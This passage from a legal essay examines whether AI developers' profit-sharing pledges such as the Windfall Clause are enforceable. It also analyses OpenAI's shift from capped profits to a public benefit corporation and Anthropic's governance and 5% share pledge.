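An ordinary company with only a remote chance of a windfall could therefore almost certainly sign today. A leading AI developer probably could too, if disinterested directors estimated the cost, recorded the benefits they expected and honestly believed the pledge was worthwhile. Courts applying the business judgment rule would not recalculate the costs and benefits. But the defense gets weaker as the company's prospects improve, and a developer that tells investors to expect vast profits would struggle to convince a judge that a windfall was improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge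 that if managers respect their duties, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

### Would the company have to pay?

Courts enforce a promise most readily when each side gives the other something. If a distributor agreed to set up charitable programs and publicize the company's gifts, the Clause would be a regular contract. If the distributor promised nothing, it could rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise because someone foreseeably acted on it. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, does not require charities to prove that they acted on a donor's promise. Courts in California and New York do require this proof, but creating a distributor would probably be enough.

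A court may, however, limit a charity's recovery to what it spent in reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts often enforce the full amount, and cite a 1902 California case in which a company collected $2,000 after spending about $1,505. A distributor that spent a few million dollars on staff and offices and then claimed $488 billion would be seeking a far larger multiple of its spending. This risk is a good reason to write the Clause as a two-sided contract.

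Shareholders who object to the Clause would have to sue soon after the company signs it, when a windfall still looks unlikely and their case is weakest. In Delaware they normally have three years to sue over a breach of fiduciary duty, starting from the wrongful act, even if they don't know about it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), shareholders challenged a ten-year shipping contract four years after the company had signed it. The court rejected their argument that every new payment was a fresh wrong, because payments under a contract that still stands are "legal obligations, not wrongs."

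To get a court to block a payment, a shareholder would have to win on the law, show harm that money could not repair, and persuade the judge that blocking the payment was fair to everyone affected. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a request to fail even if the payment breached the directors' duty, because judges are very reluctant to take contract rights away from innocent outsiders. In *In re El Paso* (2012), for example, a Delaware judge thought shareholders would probably prove wrongdoing in a merger but refused to rewrite the deal at the buyer's expense.

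*Revlon* is the main exception they discuss. The court there overrode a bidder's contract rights, but that bidder had helped the board shut out a rival. A distributor would look more innocent. Still, the outsiders in the merger cases had bargained for their rights, and a charity that gave little in return for its rights has a weaker claim to the same protection.

In a footnote to the 2020 proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether directors could lawfully sign the Clause and then break the law by honoring it. They suggest that either directors may never make a promise that could someday conflict with their duties, however unlikely the conflict, or a promise that was reasonable when made remains lawful to keep. They prefer the second answer because directors constantly make reasonable bets, some of which go badly. That seems right, since under the first rule a company could hardly sell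 insurance or guarantee a loan. But O'Keefe and colleagues cite no case that settles the point for a gift.

### Cheap ways out

Even a valid contract is of little use if breaking it costs less than keeping it. The AI researcher Jan Leike made this objection in 2020, in a critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He reasoned that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for one year. That figure is too high, because under the illustrative brackets the company would owe about $1.7 trillion in a $268 trillion economy, but even this is far more than any company has ever spent on lawyers. A single large distributor would have an equally strong reason to fight back, though it might not have the money until it won.

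John Bridge, a law student who wrote about the Clause on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at what a distributor could recover under English law. The distributor is most at risk if the developer breaks the agreement before the windfall arrives, for instance by selling its most promising technology to a company that hasn't signed. English courts award damages only for losses that seemed "not unlikely" when the parties made the contract, and they ignore chances they consider "remote speculation." A judge who doubted that one company would soon earn 1% of world output might award very little. The developer would then probably break the agreement, since it would be weighing a certain and enormous payment against a modest risk of damages.

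The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. English judges generally refuse it if the promise was a pure gift, if damages would be adequate, or if the order would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

O'Keefe and colleagues had considered such a sale and thought it would gain the developer nothing, because the price would count as profit and the developer would owe a share of it under the Clause. This assumes that the buyer pays full value in a form that the Clause covers. Bridge describes a scenario in which a controlling shareholder privately believes that a business unit is close to a windfall. The developer sells the unit for shares in the buyer and distributes those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend. If outsiders undervalue the unit, the recorded profit is small, and the shareholders still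 own a stake in the windfall.

This analysis covers only English law, although Bridge expects similar problems in other common-law countries, and it comes from a student who urged readers to consult an experienced barrister. It also matters much less once the windfall has arrived, because a judge can then read the profits in the company's accounts instead of speculating about them.

Suggested solutions include letting a panel of experts set the damages, or having both sides declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. Greenman, commenting on the series, proposed fixing the damages in advance, but English courts may strike out such terms if they look like penalties. The declaration would also create a problem in Delaware, where directors can most easily defend signing the Clause if a windfall looked very unlikely at the time. Declaring otherwise in the contract would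 help the distributor recover damages, but it would also give shareholders evidence against the board.

A pledge of shares would avoid part of this conflict. English judges treat some shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to transfer them, and the distributor would not have to prove what a future windfall was worth.

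## What do profit caps and public benefit corporations change?

Henry Ford announced his public purpose to people who had already invested in an ordinary car company. Founders can avoid his problem by writing the purpose into the company's documents before investors buy in. Directors who later spend profits on that purpose are then doing what the investors knowingly agreed to.

Delaware corporate law gives founders some room to commit a corporation to a particular purpose. Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, wrote that founders can "orient" directors' duties with a purpose clause in the charter, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. Directors must then pursue that purpose for the benefit of the corporation and its stockholders, and may not substitute one they prefer. The case concerned venture capital funds that sued over the sale of a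 start-up after promising not to. Because no purpose clause was in dispute, the remark is weaker authority than a ruling on such a clause would be.

Laster also said that nobody can remove the duty of loyalty entirely, and that a promise not to sue doesn't protect directors who harm stockholders intentionally. He added that even a narrow promise of that kind would probably be unreasonable if a company imposed it on retail investors. Partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) have more freedom to rewrite their managers' duties, and OpenAI's first for-profit company was a partnership.

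### OpenAI's cap and the stake that replaced it

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their money, with the rest going to the nonprofit. The cap was 100 times for first-round investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It also warned investors that its mission came before profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation." An investor who had accepted those terms would have had little basis for a lawsuit like the Dodges'.

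But such a cap can be renegotiated. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had agreed to let its caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply them by about six in a decade.

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped its profit caps and turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must by statute balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Investors now hold ordinary stock with no cap on its value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

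Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the capped returns would have totaled $1 trillion (100 times a $10 billion investment), the Foundation would have received all of the company's value above that amount. Under the new structure, it owns 26% of the whole company. It therefore gained if OpenAI ends up worth less than $1 trillion ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion, and lost if OpenAI ends up worth more.

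| Value of the company | Left for the nonprofit under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The first row is close to OpenAI's actual position in October 2025, when it was valued at about $500 billion. The Foundation exchanged a claim that would pay only after enormous success for stock that was already worth something. But the average depends mostly on the large outcomes. If the company will end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion, the cap has the higher expected value for the nonprofit if the chance of $5 trillion exceeds about 4.6%.

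These simplified figures treat the company's value as a sum to divide once and leave out the dilution of the Foundation's stake if OpenAI issues more shares. They also leave out a warrant that would give the Foundation additional stock if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the most successful cases. Even so, the cap resembled the Windfall Clause much more than the stake does, because the public's share under the cap grew as profits became extreme.

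### What Delaware's statute requires

Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's corporation law require a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This removes the central difficulty in *Dodge*, because a PBC's directors can openly say what Ford and the owners of craigslist said, that they gave up some profit for the public, without admitting that they broke the law.

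The statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Under Section 365, a director meets the duty to stockholders if the balancing decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." That test protects stingy boards as well as generous ones. Under a 2020 amendment, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Because Delaware companies may shield directors from damages for carelessness alone, most directors can avoid paying damages for failing to balance.

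Under section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion in stock. Holders that large are mostly investors, who have little reason to sue a company for giving away too little. The Foundation is an exception at OpenAI, but it can replace the directors without going to court.

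The Dodge brothers held 10% of Ford Motor, so they would have met the 2% threshold. They would have had to show that no sensible person would have withheld the dividend to build cheaper cars. They might still have argued that Henry Ford was abusing his control to squeeze them out, because the statute still allows ordinary claims of disloyalty.

The PBC form changes directors' duties most clearly when the company is being sold. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above what the board's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, even directors who distrusted him had to accept it. A PBC's board could have weighed the sale's effect on public debate as well as the price, which *Revlon* does not allow an ordinary board to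 do when selling control.

The PBC form also makes large gifts easier to defend. At a share price of 30 times annual earnings, 5% of a company's stock is worth one and a half years of profit, far above the 10% guide that tax law provides for gifts by ordinary corporations. A PBC's board can defend such a gift as part of the company's stated purpose, without showing that stockholders will eventually benefit.

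Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation, wrote in an explanation of its governance that this legal form permits directors to balance the public interest against stockholder value but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI accepted further duties because it began as a charity. State attorneys general oversee charities' assets, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27, provides for the nonprofit to keep control of the new public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes Delaware's own terms, which the state published the next day.

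The Foundation alone appoints and removes the PBC's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting its governance rights.

The most unusual term governs how the PBC's directors decide safety and security questions. They may consider only the mission, according to Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring and is quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes a less strict duty to rank public safety above shareholders' interests. Either version goes further than the statute, which only requires a balance, and comes close to reversing the purpose passage in *Dodge* for safety and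 security decisions.

That class does not obviously include benefit-sharing. A decision to give away profits or stock is not a safety decision, so the ordinary balancing duty applies to it. The term also depends on how OpenAI words its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, criticizes the company for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring.

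The critics worry most that the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the PBC. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not also serve on the PBC's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. As *OpenAI Report Card* notes, that meant two of the Foundation's eleven directors were not on the PBC's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

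In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned four days later after staff and investors rebelled. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so it is an imperfect test of whether the board would defend the mission. But it shows that a legal power to remove the chief executive can have little effect if staff and investors oppose its use. A researcher who has written about such guardians told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are not "really constrained any more" than they were in 2023.

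The final terms were still much stronger than OpenAI's first plan. In December 2024 it had proposed a typical PBC and an entirely separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, the coalition Hedley helped organize. Stokel-Walker reports that Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, also considers the settlement an improvement, though she thinks directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

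### Who can enforce a founding promise

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to hold it to its nonprofit origins. Like the Dodges, he had helped fund the organization he sued and later ran a competitor. But the Dodges wanted Ford to pay more of its profits to shareholders, while Musk objected to OpenAI's pursuit of private profit.

Donors are usually in a weak position to bring such a case. The law generally leaves the attorney general to enforce a charity's purposes, so a donor needs further grounds to sue, such as a contract or a gift made on definite conditions. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to stop the restructuring before trial, because it was uncertain whether Musk's early exchanges with the founders had created an enforceable promise. OpenAI denied wrongdoing, and in a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) wrote that critics' arguments,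 some of which Musk was also making in court, would "collapse under a fair account of the facts."

After the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, Musk's lawyer said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to keep fighting, Bloomberg Law reported. The case went to trial in 2026. That November, the Foundation still controlled the PBC created by the 2025 deal, so the lawsuit had not undone the restructuring. The two attorneys general obtained changes to OpenAI's governance without a trial and reserved the right to go to court if the company broke its commitments.

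### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has no parent charity, so no attorney general negotiated its terms. It relies on the PBC statute, its charter and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, repeats the three-way balancing duty and says that the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The shares began trading on November 19.

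Public investors have little power to change that purpose. A single Class F share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters and no right to profit. Holders of the publicly traded Class A stock share the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in proportion to the public's votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

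The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, holds another special share. It is a "purpose trust," which trustees run to achieve a goal rather than enrich beneficiaries, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

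The trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright, while stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though the trust would largely run the company once enough founders had left. Loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reports that the trust's governing agreement was not public as of October 2026.

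None of this requires anyone to share profits. Gadinis notes that trustees can elect directors who favor generosity but cannot make those directors' everyday decisions. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### Anthropic's 5% pledge

Eight days before the filing, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. Anthropic presented it as an alternative to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives.

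Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the filing's more exact terms. Anthropic has contributed 846,840,960 shares, equal to 5% of its fully diluted stock on June 30, 2026. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the price at the public offering. The price must hold above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. If the board approved every step, total contributions to the fund would be roughly 7% at 1.5 times the offering price and 15% at about 7.6 times. The contribution would grow with the company's success, as it would under the Windfall Clause, but the Clause would make the increase compulsory.

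Anthropic still controls even the first 5%. The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, and the board decides who receives anything until it approves a governance structure for the fund. A distributor under the Windfall Clause would have a contract and could sue for payment, whereas Anthropic's announcement alone gives no charity a comparable claim on the fund.

| Term | What is fixed | What is left to choice |
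|---|---|---|
| Balancing duty | The statute requires directors to consider all three interests | How much weight each interest gets |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | It elects three directors and nominates a fourth | Whom it chooses, and what they then decide |
| First 5% of stock | Anthropic has put the shares in the fund | When the fund gives anything away, and to whom |
| Further steps of up to 2% | The price milestones | Whether the board adds any shares at all |

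Anthropic says "roughly 20%" of its shares will go to the public good, a figure that combines the fund with other promises. One of these is a program that matches employees' stock donations. The program cost the company $541 million in 2025, and directors' duties apply to it because the company pays for it.

A director's duty to stockholders does not prevent the co-founders from keeping their pledge to give away 80% of their own Anthropic stock, because people may generally give their own property to whomever they like. Henry Ford could likewise have given the public all of the $11.2 million he received from the court-ordered dividend. The founders also would not lose control by giving away their stock. Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote.

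### Does the legal form change what companies do?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) concludes that the companies have different structures but all resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest." She attributes this to the cost of AI, because a company that must keep raising billions of dollars has to please its funders, whatever its charter allows.

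This is a serious objection to relying on the PBC form, and it fits the statute, which leaves the balance to directors whom investors can pressure. But it is harder to show that the form makes no difference. Competition may lead rival companies to behave alike, and the cases where a charter would matter most, such as a hostile bid or a very large gift, are rare. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly." The other publicly traded PBCs, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so they offer little guidance.

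The companies' best reply is that their structures give someone both the right and a reason to object. Anthropic's trustees don't profit from its growth, and OpenAI's Foundation can dismiss the whole board. The 5% contribution is also some evidence against Lévesque's conclusion, because no law required it. But it has cost stockholders little so far, and it will be better evidence once the fund gives away a substantial amount.

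Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their directors must have a reason connected to stockholders for any gift. Meta's directors relied on that duty when they defeated McRitchie's lawsuit. Ordinary corporations can still make pledges. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto "Don't be evil", which had no legal force there. In the same document, the founders wrote that they intended to contribute about 1% of the company's equity and profits to philanthropy. A board can defend a gift of that size as good for the company's reputation. It would have much more trouble defending 20%, whereas a PBC's directors could at least argue that the public benefit justified it.
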